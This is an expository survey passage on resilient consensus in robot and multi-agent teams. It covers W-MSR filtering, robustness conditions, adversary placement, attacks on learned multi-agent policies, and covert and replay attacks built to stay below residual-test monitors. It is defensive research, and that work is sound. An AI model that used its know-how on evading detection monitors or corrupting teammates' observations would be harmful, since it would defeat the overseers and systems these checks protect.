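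The proof that the condition is sufficient tracks the highest and lowest values among the normal agents over time. W-MSR never lets the highest rise or the lowest fall, so each approaches a limit. If the two limits differed, all the agents with values near or above the upper limit would form one group, and all those with values near or below the lower limit would form another. Because the network is (F+1, F+1)-robust and at most F agents are malicious, at least one normal agent in these groups would have F + 1 or more neighbours outside its own group.

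Suppose this agent is in the upper group. Its neighbours outside the group all have lower values, and it discards at most F of them, so at least one lower value enters its average and reduces it. The weights have a fixed minimum, so this reduction cannot become negligible. LeBlanc and colleagues choose the group boundaries so that the agent leaves the upper group and normal agents outside the group cannot enter it. At least one of the groups loses a normal agent at every step, so eventually one group has none left. If it is the upper group, the highest normal value has fallen below the limit it approaches from above, which is impossible. The lower group leads to the same contradiction, so the two limits must be equal and the team agrees.

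### The gap in the F-local condition

This argument assumes at most F malicious agents in total. Under an F-local bound there may be far more, and they might include every well-connected agent in one of the groups. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore require more outside neighbours. If a normal agent has 2F + 1 of them, at most F are compromised and at least F + 1 are normal. The agent discards at most F values on that side, so it keeps a value from at least one normal outside neighbour.

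For every F, there is a 2F-robust network that fails. The one for F = 1 has ten agents. One normal agent starts at the lowest value in the network and receives values from only two others, one normal and one malicious. It discards the normal neighbour's higher value, and the malicious neighbour always reports the lowest value, so the agent never changes its own. Another normal agent is stuck at the highest value in the same way. The requirement of (2F+1)-robustness therefore cannot be lowered in general. Some less robust networks still succeed, but the 2013 conditions do not identify which ones.

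Yuan and Ishii (2024) narrow this gap in *Asynchronous Approximate Byzantine Consensus*. They call a network (F+1)-strictly robust if it is still (F+1)-robust after the removal of any set of agents that the adversary might control. They prove that this property is sufficient to withstand F-local malicious agents and that every (2F+1)-robust network has it. Some networks with the property are not (2F+1)-robust. Any network that withstands F-local malicious agents must be (F+1, F+1)-robust, since having F malicious agents in total is one case of the F-local bound. Some networks still meet this necessary condition but not the sufficient one.

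### Byzantine agents need a stronger network

Against Byzantine agents, the network that remains after removing the compromised agents and their links must be (F+1)-robust. If it is not, it contains two groups in which no agent has more than F normal neighbours outside its own group. When one group holds low values and the other holds high values, the Byzantine agents send low values to the first and high values to the second, and neither group's values ever change.

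*A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives different conditions. It states that F-total Byzantine agents require the same condition as F-total malicious ones, and that for F-local Byzantine agents the whole network must be (F+1)-robust. A network of three agents that all hear one another is a counterexample to both claims. With F = 1, it is both (2,2)-robust and 2-robust, so it meets both conditions. Suppose two normal agents start at 10 and 14, and the third is Byzantine and always sends 10 to the first and 14 to the second. The first discards 14 and stays at 10, and the second discards 10 and stays at 14, so they never agree. The original condition correctly excludes this network, because the two normal agents alone are only 1-robust.

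Under W-MSR with F = 1, four agents are enough to tolerate one Byzantine agent. In the earlier example, the Byzantine agent kept three averaging agents, at 10, 12 and 14, from agreeing by sending them 50, 12 and −26 respectively. Under W-MSR, the agent at 10 discards 50, the agent at 12 discards 10 and 14, and the agent at 14 discards −26, so all three move to 12 in a single step. Other false values could do more harm, but none could prevent agreement, because three agents that all hear one another are 2-robust.

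This higher requirement is not specific to W-MSR. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) proves that an equivalent network condition is necessary for any rule in which an agent computes its next value from its own value and those its neighbours have just sent, and in which the normal agents' values stay within the range they spanned at the previous step.

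Their proof starts with an agent and its group at 0. The agent hears negative values from up to F neighbours and positive values from up to F others. If the neighbours reporting negative values are compromised, every normal value is 0 or higher, so the agent must not go below 0. If those reporting positive values are compromised, it must not go above 0. The agent cannot tell these cases apart, so it has to stay at 0. An adversary can use this to hold one group at a low value and another at a high one.

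Vaidya and colleagues also show that the team must have at least 3F + 1 agents, as in the generals problem, and that each agent must have at least 2F + 1 neighbours. These requirements are easy to check, but meeting them does not guarantee success. For F = 2, the minimum is seven agents with five neighbours each. The network of two groups of four meets both requirements, with eight agents that each have five neighbours, but it still stalls.

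### The cost in agents and links

A network of n agents can be at most n/2-robust, rounded up, because if the agents are split into two halves, an agent in one half can have at most the whole of the other half as outside neighbours. A (2F+1)-robust network therefore needs at least 4F + 1 agents, which is five for F = 1 and 21 for F = 5. Smaller teams can sometimes do without the guarantee that requires this robustness. If all agents hear one another, the F-local and F-total bounds are the same, so 2F + 1 agents are enough to withstand F malicious ones, which is nearly half the team.

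A large network can be robust even if each agent has few links. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that an (r,s)-robust network stays (r,s)-robust when a new agent joins, provided the new agent hears at least r + s − 1 existing agents. A designer can therefore start with 2F + 1 agents that all hear one another, then add agents one at a time, each hearing any 2F + 1 existing agents. The resulting network withstands F malicious agents in total. With F = 1, a team of a thousand needs only three incoming links for each agent added. Adding agents does not by itself raise the tolerance, so the guarantee for that team still covers only one malicious agent.

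Checking whether an existing network is robust is much harder. LeBlanc and colleagues had no efficient method, so they tested every pair of non-overlapping groups of agents. Their 14-agent network has about 2.4 million such pairs, and a 30-agent network has about 100 trillion. If the links change as robots move, a designer cannot repeat this test at every step. The theorems for changing networks help a little, since they require robustness only at some steps, as long as the gaps between those steps never exceed a fixed length.

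If the network falls short, some agents may still be able to follow a trusted value. In Lee and Panagou's scheme, leaders start with their flags set to yes, and a follower sets its flag to yes once at least 2F + 1 neighbours report yes. Followers with a yes flag then run W-MSR, while the others hold their values and send nothing. The adversary's false flags can affect which followers take part, but every normal follower whose flag keeps returning to yes will converge to the leaders' value once that value stops changing.

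### Relaying values over several links

Agents can also make up for missing links by passing on one another's values. Yuan and Ishii give an example with seven agents, one of them Byzantine. The Byzantine agent has two-way links with the other six and sends each a different false value. The network does not meet the Byzantine condition for F = 1, and in their simulation the normal agents fail to agree under W-MSR. When values can travel over two links, the same network meets the two-link version of the condition, and the normal agents agree. An earlier method, which floods every value through the whole network, would need paths of up to six links.

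Relaying makes the F-local bound harder to satisfy, because the bound then applies to every agent whose values can reach a given agent. In the ring of nine, each normal agent has one compromised neighbour. If values travel over two links, each normal agent receives values from four others, two of which are compromised, so the same set of compromised agents is no longer 1-local. Longer paths give normal agents more independent routes for true values but also expose them to more agents that may be compromised. Agents must also send more messages and know the layout of the network as far out as the values travel.

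The exchange is worthwhile in some networks. Yuan and Ishii simulate 17 agents, two of them Byzantine but far enough apart to satisfy the 1-local bound over two links. The normal agents reach agreement if they relay values over two links, but not if they use only their neighbours' values. The flooding method relies on an F-total bound, so it would have to allow for F = 2 here. Each agent would then need at least five neighbours, and some have fewer.

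If values can travel any distance in a network with two-way links, connectivity becomes the right measure. Yuan and Ishii show that for F-total Byzantine agents, their condition is then equivalent to an older one, which requires at least 3F + 1 agents and a connectivity of at least 2F + 1. The two groups of four meet both requirements for F = 2. With unlimited relaying, this network could therefore withstand two Byzantine agents, even though it stalls with no compromised agents when its members use only their neighbours' values.

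Yuan and Ishii also consider agents that update at different times and receive delayed messages. The condition for Byzantine agents stays the same. For F-total malicious agents, their sufficient condition is stronger than the one for teams that update together. This is plausibly because a malicious agent can change its value between steps, so neighbours that update at different times may act on different values even though the agent sent everyone the same value at each step.

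### Positions, speeds and other lists of numbers

W-MSR sorts single numbers, but a robot's position has two or three coordinates. Liao and colleagues state that most of the results in their survey extend to several dimensions. The simplest extension is to filter each coordinate separately, which keeps every coordinate within its own starting range. The resulting position can still be unacceptable, even when each coordinate is acceptable on its own.

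Suppose three drones are searching three areas for a target, and each reports the probability that the target is in each area. They start with (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), all hear one another, and use F = 1. None of them is compromised. For the first area, the drone at 1 hears two zeros, discards one and moves to 0.5, while the drones at 0 discard the 1 and stay at 0. The same happens for the other areas, so all three drones converge to (0, 0, 0), which would mean that the target is in none of the areas. Each value stays between 0 and 1, but the three values no longer add up to 1, as probabilities must. For positions, filtering keeps robots inside a box around their starting points, but the box can include places outside the region between those points.

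Vehicles that control their acceleration need another adjustment, because they cannot jump to a new position. Liao and colleagues describe a rule in which each vehicle discards extreme positions, as in W-MSR, and also brakes in proportion to its own speed. Against F-total malicious agents, the network must again be (F+1, F+1)-robust. If the vehicles are already moving, the safe interval is wider than the range of starting positions, since they need room to slow down. They also end at rest, so this result covers vehicles that gather or form up in one place but not, by itself, a convoy that has to keep moving.

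### What happens if F is wrong

Every W-MSR guarantee assumes that the normal agents have a correct value for F. Yuan and Ishii present this assumption as common practice. The four-agent example shows why it matters. The table gives the values that the three normal agents approach for each choice of F when the fourth agent always reports 50.

| F | Normal agents start at | They approach |
|---|---|---|
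| 0 | 10, 12, 14 | 50, 50, 50 |
| 1 | 10, 12, 14 | 13, 13, 13 |
| 2 | 10, 12, 14 | 12, 12, 14 |
| 3 | 10, 12, 14 | 10, 12, 14 |

If F is too low, the filter does not protect the normal agents. With F = 0, the rule is plain averaging. With F = 1, the team still drifts to 50 if a fifth agent joins and reports 50 at every step, because one of the two 50s always passes the filter, as it did when one agent posed as two. The filter slows the drift a little but does not limit how far it goes.

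If F is set too high, even as a precaution, the normal agents stay within their starting range but may discard too many honest reports to reach agreement. With F = 3 in the four-agent team, each normal agent discards every report that differs from its own value. In the two groups of four, F = 2 causes a stall even without an adversary, whereas F = 1 lets the same network withstand one malicious agent.

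Setting F too low is also harder to notice than setting it too high, which visibly keeps the team from agreeing. With F too low, the team may agree perfectly on a value that the adversary chose, as the unprotected team did on 50.

Part of the objection can be answered because F is an upper limit, so the agents don't need to know exactly how many of them are compromised. A designer can set F to the largest value that the network supports, and the guarantee then covers every smaller number as well. If the adversary controls more agents than that, no other choice of F would restore the guarantee. The designer does need to know how robust the network is. This is feasible to determine if the network was built link by link for a chosen F, but difficult if the links depend on the robots' positions.

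A local bound is also easier to accept in large teams. LeBlanc and colleagues consider it an advantage that the F-local model assumes nothing about the total number of compromised agents, and Yuan and Ishii argue that the model suits large networks because the adversary's agents may be spread out. But the claim that no normal agent has more than F compromised neighbours still needs justification, because the adversary could just as well concentrate its agents around one victim.

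Setting no limit on the number of compromised agents requires stronger assumptions elsewhere. Liao and colleagues cite a result that a team can withstand any number of adversaries only if it contains a connected dominating set, which is a linked group of agents that includes a neighbor of every agent outside it. Presumably the adversary must be unable to compromise the members of this group, since every connected network with two-way links contains such a group. The designer would then have to guarantee that particular agents are secure instead of limiting how many are compromised. Another approach is to identify and exclude the compromised agents, but Liao and colleagues consider this impractical in large distributed systems because each agent would have to process too much information.

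None of these answers shows that a small F is realistic, since the theorems take the bound as given. If compromises are independent, for example because an adversary has to capture robots one at a time, a bound of one or two may be reasonable for a short mission. But if all the robots run the same software, an adversary who finds one flaw might be able to take over every robot it can reach, possibly the whole team at once.

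## Which agents the adversary takes

A limit of F compromised agents leaves open which F they are, and two sets of the same size can have very different effects. Placement is therefore a separate part of the threat model, and researchers handle it in four main ways:

- Worst case: the adversary studies the network and takes the agents that suit it best. The W-MSR guarantees cover this case because they hold for every set of agents within the bound.
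- Random: chance picks the agents. This suits faults, or an adversary that takes whichever robots it happens to reach.
- Fixed in advance: the experimenter names the compromised agents before the run, for instance the one with the most neighbours.
- Moving: the adversary gives up one agent and takes another while the team is working.

Suppose four agents, numbered 1 to 4, stand in a line, and each averages its own value with its neighbors' values, weighting them all equally. The adversary controls two of the agents, one that always reports 0 and one that always reports 9. Researchers who study how opinions spread call an agent that never changes its value "stubborn".

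With the stubborn agents at the two ends, agents 2 and 3 can rest only where each equals the average of the three values it uses:

x_2 = (0 + x_2 + x_3)/3 and x_3 = (x_2 + x_3 + 9)/3.

The first equation gives x_3 = 2x_2, and the second then gives x_2 = 3 and x_3 = 6. The normal agents stay 3 apart forever, whatever their starting values.

If both stubborn agents are at one end and the reports are the same as before, with 9 from agent 1 and 0 from agent 2, the normal agents agree completely on 0, a value that the adversary chose. Agent 4 hears only agent 3, so the two must end up equal, and agent 3 can then settle only at 0. The report of 9 has no effect because only agent 2 hears it, and agent 2 ignores it. The table gives all six possible pairs.

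| Agent reporting 0 | Agent reporting 9 | Normal agents approach | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 and 6 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 and 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 and 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 and 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The worst placement depends on the adversary's goal. An adversary that wants to keep the normal agents apart should take the middle two agents, while one that wants them to agree on its own value should take two neighbours at one end. A randomly chosen pair would produce an average gap of 3.5, well below the 9 that an adversary could achieve by choosing the pair.

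### Where stubborn agents pull the others

The same calculation works for any fixed network under plain averaging. A hypothetical token starts at normal agent i. At each step it moves to one of the agents whose values its current agent uses, with probability equal to the weight given to that agent's value. It can also stay put, because an agent gives some weight to its own value. A stubborn agent gives all its weight to itself, so a token that reaches one stops there.

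After one step, the average starting value at the token's position is exactly x_i[1], because the probabilities are the weights. Repeating the argument, x_i[t] is the average starting value at the token's position after t steps. If every normal agent has a path of arrows leading to it from some stubborn agent, the token eventually reaches a stubborn agent with probability 1. Let h_ik be the probability that it stops at stubborn agent k, which always reports s_k. Then

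x_i approaches the sum of h_ik s_k, taken over all stubborn agents k.

The probabilities sum to one, so each normal agent's limit is a weighted average of the stubborn values and doesn't depend on the normal agents' starting values. In the first line-up, a token from agent 2 reaches agent 1 first with probability 2/3 and agent 4 first with probability 1/3, so agent 2's limit is 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 9 = 3.

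Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, prove this result for a model in which agents average their neighbours' opinions. They also interpret the model as an electrical circuit in which each link is an identical resistor and each stubborn agent is held at a fixed voltage. The normal agents' opinions converge to the voltages at their points in the circuit. For example, if 9 volts is applied across three equal resistors in series, the two points between them are at 3 and 6 volts.

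*Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) also assumes the condition about paths, and treats any agents that no stubborn agent influences as a separate network. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) points out that stubborn agents with different values prevent the whole group from reaching consensus. The normal members can still agree among themselves if all their tokens stop at the same stubborn agent. The last two rows of the table are examples.

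With only one stubborn agent, every token stops at that agent, so in a network with two-way links its position affects only the speed of convergence. The remaining gap eventually halves about every 8.3 steps if the stubborn agent is at an end of the line of four, and about every 3.8 steps if it is one of the middle two. Ghaderi and Srikant were interested in speed because an advertiser with a small budget wants to know which people to convince first, and an adversary has the same problem when choosing agents.

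Their model also allows partly stubborn agents, which keep giving some weight to their own starting opinion. Each behaves as if it had an extra neighbour that always reports that opinion. Normal agents could use this as a defence. In the line where agent 2 always reports 0, suppose agents 3 and 4 start at 3 and 6, and each includes its starting value in its average with the same weight as the other values. They then settle at 2.4 and 4.2 instead of the adversary's 0, but they no longer agree with each other.

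### Placement against a filtering team

Under W-MSR, agents discard different reports at different steps, so the weights in the token argument keep changing, but it still matters which agents the adversary takes. LeBlanc and colleagues give an example of a network that is 3-robust but not (3,3)-robust. The adversary can prevent the normal agents from reaching consensus if it takes agents 5 and 6, but they still reach consensus if it takes agents 1 and 4.

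The second pair is harmless because it is 1-local, meaning no normal agent has both as neighbours. Each normal agent can then run W-MSR with F = 1, for which 3-robustness is enough. The result for agents 5 and 6 assumes that the two compromised agents could be anywhere in the network, so the normal agents use F = 2 and would need a (3,3)-robust network. The two cases differ in the filter setting as well as the placement. Designers must usually set F before they know which agents the adversary will take, so they can't count on the compromised agents being 1-local.

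A network that fails the robustness condition for F compromised agents has at least one set of F agents that can prevent consensus, but it may withstand many other sets of that size. A simulation with randomly placed adversaries can therefore succeed on a network with no guarantee of consensus.

### Adversaries that move

So far the adversary has controlled the same agents throughout. *Resilient Consensus Against Mobile Malicious Agents* (Wang, Ishii and colleagues, 2020) studies an adversary that can release one agent and take another. The bound F then applies to the number of agents it controls at any one time, but over a long run it may have controlled every member of the team. Something similar could happen if malware spreads between robots while an operator or an automatic timer keeps resetting the infected ones.

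An agent that the adversary has just released may still hold a false value in memory and report it. Suppose four agents all receive one another's values and use W-MSR with F = 1. Three are normal and agree on 12, while the compromised fourth reports 50. The adversary then moves to the third agent and makes it report 50. The fourth agent follows the protocol again, but it still holds 50 and reports that value. Although the adversary controls only one agent at a time, the other two agents now each receive two false values, which is more than the filter allows for. Each discards one 50 and averages the other with the two remaining 12s to get 24.7.

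W-MSR also never discards an agent's own value, so the released agent still counts its own 50 and moves only to 37.3. Wang and colleagues therefore make agents discard their own value if it is extreme, as they would any other report. They adapt three models of adversary movement from computer science, which differ in when the adversary can move and whether a released agent knows it was compromised.

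| When the adversary can move | Does a released agent know? | Bad or missing values per step | Smallest team if all hear one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only while agents are sending | It does not need to | Up to F false | 2F + 1 |
| At any point in a step | Yes, so it stays silent for a step | Up to F false and F missing | 3F + 1 |
| At any point in a step | No | Up to 2F false | 4F + 1 |

In the last case, agents discard the 2F highest and 2F lowest values. If the example had a fifth agent at 12, every agent would sort 12, 12, 12, 50 and 50, discard two values from each end, and take 12. This would also correct the released agent in one step.

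An adversary that moves between agents is harder to tolerate when agents do not all hear one another. Wang and colleagues' conditions for such networks require every agent to hear more than half the team. In a team of 20 with F = 1, each agent needs at least 13 neighbours under the first model in the table, 14 under the second and 15 under the third. These conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For the first model, they require a team of at least eight, although three agents are enough if all hear one another.

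The network needs less connectivity if released agents have longer to recover. If an agent knows that it was compromised and stays silent for two steps, a (4F+1, 2F+1)-robust network is sufficient, regardless of the team's size. For F = 1, a designer could enlarge such a network using LeBlanc and colleagues' construction, giving each new agent seven incoming links. Three are enough when a single agent is malicious and the adversary never switches to another. The lower requirement depends on agents noticing that they were compromised, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may be hard in practice.

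These models let the adversary jump to any agent, but *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Link Reconfiguration to Reduce Malicious Input Controllability* (2026) limits it to one sensor at a time and lets it move only to sensors within a set number of links. The defender responds by activating extra links, and the payoff measures how much control the false input gives the adversary over the network. A distance limit is natural for an adversary that must be physically close to its target, but it could badly underestimate one that connects over the internet.

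### Placement as a game

When the defender can also choose agents to protect or monitor, each side's best choice depends on the other's. *A Game-theoretic Framework for Security-aware Sensor Placement Problem in Networked Control Systems* (2018) models this as a zero-sum game for a team in which followers track a leader. The attacker picks up to f agents at which to inject false signals, and the defender picks up to f followers at which to install detectors.

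A game between an attacker and a defender may have no Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone, unless the players randomise. Suppose the defender can protect only one of two equally valuable agents, and an attack succeeds only on the unprotected one. If the defender protects the agent under attack, the attacker wants to switch to the other, and the defender then wants to follow.

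The choice of agents can depend on who moves first. *Attack Resilient Interconnected Second Order Systems* (2019) studies an attacker and a defender who each pick one agent, in teams whose members control their acceleration. The game always has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side commits first and the other responds, but it has a Nash equilibrium only under certain conditions. When the defender moves first, its best choice is the agent with the most neighbours, provided a constant in the model exceeds a threshold that depends on the network.

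In worst-case placement, the designer commits to a network and a filter, and the adversary then picks its agents knowing both. This order is realistic for equipment that is hard to change after deployment, but it may be too pessimistic if the designer can keep the choice secret or change it regularly.

### Choosing victims in learned teams

When agents run learned policies, the communication graph is a poor guide to which agent matters most, because the effect of an attack also depends on what the policies do with their inputs. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, introduced what they describe as the first strategy for selecting victims in cooperative MARL. Their attack, c-MBA, alters what agents observe rather than the messages they send. It works in three stages:

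1. The attacker trains a neural network to predict the team's next state from its current state and actions. It also chooses a failure state, such as a walking robot that has stopped moving forward.
2. At each time step, it searches for small changes to the agents' observations that would bring the predicted next state closer to failure.
3. A second network divides the disturbance among the agents. The attacker adjusts these shares together with the changes themselves, then attacks only the agents with the largest shares.

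A separate yes-or-no decision for every agent would make the search much harder, so the attacker uses shares instead. To calculate the shares, the attacker needs every agent's state.

Pham and colleagues tested c-MBA on simulated robots whose joints are divided among several agents. On a running robot with six agents, one per joint, the learned choice of victims reduced the team's reward by 80% more than a random choice, 33% more than attacking fixed agents, and 35% more than a greedy method that tried every possible set at each step. With only two agents controlling the same robot, the learned choice was about as good as a random one. For a four-legged robot, they report extra losses of up to 267% compared with a random choice, 486% compared with the greedy method and 30% compared with fixed agents. The 267% figure is uncertain because elsewhere they describe it as a gain over a simpler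 version of their own method.

The adversary in *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) is a link attacker that controls no agent. At each attacked step, it alters some of the messages that one agent, the victim, receives. It has white-box knowledge, meaning it knows the internals of the policies it attacks.

The method relies on gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in an input would affect a chosen quantity, called the loss. For each agent, the attacker calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to every message the agent receives. It adds up the absolute values within each message to get a score, and uses the scores for three decisions:

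- Which messages: the k messages with the highest scores.
- Which victim: the agent whose top k scores have the largest total.
- Which moments: the steps at which that total exceeds a threshold.

The simplest loss rewards any change in the victim's action, but another action may be just as good for the team. Standen and colleagues therefore added two alternatives. The maximum loss pushes the victim towards the action its own policy rates worst. The weighted loss favours each action in proportion to how much worse the policy rates it than the best one, which makes the attack somewhat less damaging but more likely to succeed.

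The experiments covered five environments, two kinds of communication and three attack rates, for a total of thirty scenarios. The environments were a navigation game, two versions of a game in which three predators chase prey, and two road networks where vehicles must avoid collisions, one with up to 5 vehicles and the other with up to 20. Agents either shared their full observations or used RIAL, in which they learned to choose from a small set of messages. The earlier methods used for comparison chose the victim and when to attack using measures from attacks on single agents, and chose the messages at random.

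The combined methods improved the attack in half of the thirty scenarios. The table gives average collisions per episode on the larger road network with shared observations, where an unattacked team averaged 0.14.

| Method | 25% of steps attacked | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient choice, weighted loss | 13.6 | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| Gradient choice, maximum loss | 11.9 | 18.0 | 14.1 |
| Gap between best- and worst-rated action | 8.1 | 15.2 | 22.0 |
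| Ratio of best to worst rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The gradient methods did best when the attacker could act on at most half the steps, but an older method did better at the highest attack rate. The choice of victim and moment can matter a lot. The method in the last row changed the victim's action at every attacked step but caused almost no collisions, apparently because it chose situations in which the action made little difference.

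RIAL teams were much harder to disrupt. On the same roads, the gradient methods caused at most 0.19 collisions per episode, compared with 0.16 without an attack. Some attacks improved the team's performance. In the navigation game with shared observations, the gradient methods raised the team's reward from 1.56 to about 1.98 at the lowest attack rate. Standen and colleagues attribute such cases to imperfect training. The method relies on the policies' ratings of their actions, so it can pick the wrong target when those ratings are wrong.

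### Do random tests understate the risk?

The evidence suggests that an adversary can do more harm if it can choose which agents to take. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the most direct comparison. Its method first searches for the most vulnerable agents, then trains the most harmful policy for them. This beat every other selection method tested in 17 of 18 tasks. Simple rules and an earlier learning-based method did only slightly better than random selection. In a simulated battle, for example, a rule based on how central an agent is failed because agents on the front line were more vulnerable than those in the middle of the crowd. Testers who replace random selection with a plausible rule of thumb may therefore still miss most of the danger.

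That adversary controls its agents' actions, and c-MBA corrupts their observations, so neither result directly measures the effect of choosing which agents send false reports. Standen and colleagues study messages, but neither of their experiments includes a randomly chosen victim. They do compare chosen messages with random ones. In one of the predator games, with the weighted loss and three quarters of steps attacked, choosing the messages increased the loss of reward from 14.8 to 18.5. On the larger road network, choosing them made little difference, and random messages sometimes did more harm.

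How much random placement underestimates the attack also depends on the team. In a team that uses plain averaging over a two-way network, a single stubborn agent pulls all the others to its value from any position, so testing with a randomly placed agent would give the right outcome and only the wrong speed. The choice of agent probably matters more when a few members have much more influence than the rest.

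In a small team, a tester can try every placement, meaning every choice of which agents are compromised. Six agents have 15 possible pairs, and 20 agents have 1,140 possible sets of three. With 100 agents and five compromised, there are about 75 million sets, and if the team's behavior is learned, each set may need its own newly trained attack. At that size, a tester has to search for bad placements without trying them all, and a search that finds none does not prove that none exist.

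## What the adversary knows and how it avoids detection

An adversary has to know something about the team to find the agents whose compromise would do the most damage. Once it controls them, it also needs knowledge to avoid detection, because a report that no honest agent would send may expose a compromised agent. A threat model therefore has to state what the adversary knows and what kind of monitor it has to evade.

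### Knowing, reading and changing

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, describe an adversary by three kinds of resource. They consider a single control loop, in which sensors send measurements over a network to a controller, and the controller sends commands back to motors or valves. The resources are the axes of what they call the attack space, which they first set out in a shorter paper, *Attack models and scenarios for networked control systems*:

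- System knowledge is what the adversary knows in advance about the physical process, the controller and the monitor.
- Disclosure resources are the measurements and commands that it can read during the attack.
- Disruption resources are the data that it can change or block, together with any direct physical interference.

The adversary's behaviour is then a function, called the attack policy:

a_k = g(K, I_k).

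K is the adversary's advance knowledge, I_k is everything it has read up to time step k, and a_k is the false data or physical interference it injects at that step. The disruption resources determine which parts of the system a_k can reach.

| Attack | Advance knowledge needed | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None | Some data | Nothing |
| Replay | None for the false data | The data it will later replace | The same data |
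| Covert | Process, controller and monitor | Measurements and commands | All measurements and commands |

An eavesdropper does no direct harm, but the data it collects can support a later attack. A replay attacker records normal measurements, then plays them back while it interferes with the physical process. It needs no model of the process because the recording is genuine. But if some sensors still send true data, it has to know the process well enough to interfere only in ways those sensors do not register.

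A covert attacker uses its model to cancel the visible effects of its interference. Suppose it changes a command so that a robot moves 2 metres too far east. It calculates that the position reading will be 2 metres too high and subtracts 2 metres from the reading before the controller receives it. The controller then receives exactly what it would have received without the attack. If the model is slightly wrong and the robot moves 2.1 metres too far, a discrepancy of 0.1 metres remains. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that such attacks are provably undetectable when the attacker has complete knowledge and access to both measurements and commands.

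### The same axes in a team

In a team of agents, the most useful things to know are these:

- The controller's rule, such as the averaging weights, the value of F in W-MSR or the internals of a learned policy. This is advance knowledge.
- The network. An adversary can know a fixed network in advance, but if the robots move, it has to keep reading who hears whom.
- The other agents' states. These belong to the disclosure axis. A compromised agent can always read what its neighbours send it, so no adversary inside the team is completely blind.
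- The identity and plans of fellow attackers. These are advance knowledge if the attackers agree on a plan beforehand, but if they coordinate during the mission, they need a channel of their own.

The disruption axis covers the compromised agents' reports and movements. A single compromised agent can carry out something close to a covert attack, because it controls its own reports and movements and has a copy of its control rule. It can go wherever the adversary wants while reporting the positions that an honest agent would have reported. Its reports alone could not expose it, but a teammate with a camera or range sensor might.

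The malicious agents in LeBlanc and colleagues' model may know everything on the list. In the four-agent team, the adversary that always reports 50 uses none of this knowledge, so its g is a constant, yet it still shifts the normal agents' agreement from 12 to 13 under W-MSR with F = 1.

An adversary that knows the rule and everyone's values can do slightly better by reporting, at each step, the highest value that any normal agent currently holds. The agent holding that value discards only reports strictly above its own, so it includes the false report in its average. The team then settles at 13.2, only 0.2 higher than it would if the adversary lacked this knowledge. The knowledge would matter more to an adversary that wanted to steer the team to one particular value.

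### Access to learned policies

Researchers who attack learned policies classify adversaries mainly by their access to the policy. A white-box attacker knows the network's structure and weights, so it can calculate which small change to an input would do the most harm. A black-box attacker knows neither, so it commonly trains a substitute policy and develops its attack on that, because an input that misleads one network often misleads another trained for the same task. To train the substitute, it needs either the original training environment or records of what the agents observed and did. An observation-only attacker has no records of the agents' actions, so it can't copy the policy in this way.

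An attacker can have white-box access without being omniscient. It could hold a full copy of one agent's policy but not know the other agents' current states or the plans of other attackers. Attackers also differ in what they can change. A malicious agent in LeBlanc and colleagues' model can report any number, however large, but it controls only its own reports. Attackers of learned policies can often reach every agent's inputs, but may change each number only slightly.

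### How much harm a nearly blind attacker can do

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested adversaries that see no policies, actions or rewards and cannot use the training environment. They can only add a small amount, up to a fixed limit, to each number that the agents observe. The study therefore concerns corrupted observations rather than false messages, but it is informative about how much access an attacker needs. It includes two attacks, both meant to give teammates conflicting pictures of their surroundings:

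- The Align attack reads the agents' observations. It trains a neural network to predict each agent's observations from those of its teammates, then chooses the changes that make this prediction as wrong as possible.
- The Hadamard attack reads nothing. It raises or lowers each number by the full limit, in patterns that are at right angles to one another. If two agents each observe a target's coordinates, for instance, it shifts the target along one diagonal for the first agent and along the other diagonal for the second.

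Andam and colleagues tested their attacks on 22 tasks from three standard sets, with teams of 3 to 27 agents. In ten tasks, agents collect food on a grid; in six, robots fetch shelves in a warehouse; and the other six are simulated battles. They compared their attacks with a white-box attack and with the most harmful of several kinds of random noise.

The Align attack reduced the team's reward in all three sets. About 1,000 steps of recorded observations were enough, and using up to 100,000 made no noticeable difference. The Hadamard attack matched or beat Align in several tasks where agents could see little of their surroundings, but in three of the six battles it did little better than random noise.

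Andam and colleagues also measured how much longer the food-collecting teams took under the Align attack. The table gives the least and most affected of the ten tasks.

| Largest change to any number | Least affected task | Most affected task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% shorter | 34% longer |
| 0.25 | 4% longer | 189% longer |
| 0.75 | 12% longer | 286% longer |

A nearly blind attacker can therefore do serious harm, but at the smallest limit the delay was 12% or less in eight of the ten tasks. Reading the observations also helped the attacker choose its victims. When it could reach only some of the agents, it used the Align network to pick them and the Hadamard patterns to attack them. Picking victims this way reduced the team's reward by more than picking them at random did, by an average of 11.5 percentage points in the food tasks and about 6 points in the other two sets.

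"No access" refers only to information. Even the Hadamard attacker must be able to alter what the agents observe and must know how many numbers each observation contains. Gaining the ability to alter observations could be harder than obtaining a copy of the policy.

### The residual test

Many monitors for control systems use a residual test. At each step, the monitor uses a model to predict the next value and compares the prediction with the value it receives. The difference is called the residual, and the monitor raises an alarm if it reaches a threshold. The monitor then moves its estimate at least partway towards the received value and predicts again.

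Honest values also produce residuals, because sensors are noisy and no model is exact. Teixeira and colleagues set the threshold at the largest average residual expected in normal operation, plus a margin that the designer chooses to keep false alarms acceptably rare. An attack is stealthy if the residual stays below the threshold at every step. According to Anand and colleagues, some researchers also consider adversaries willing to risk detection by slightly exceeding the threshold.

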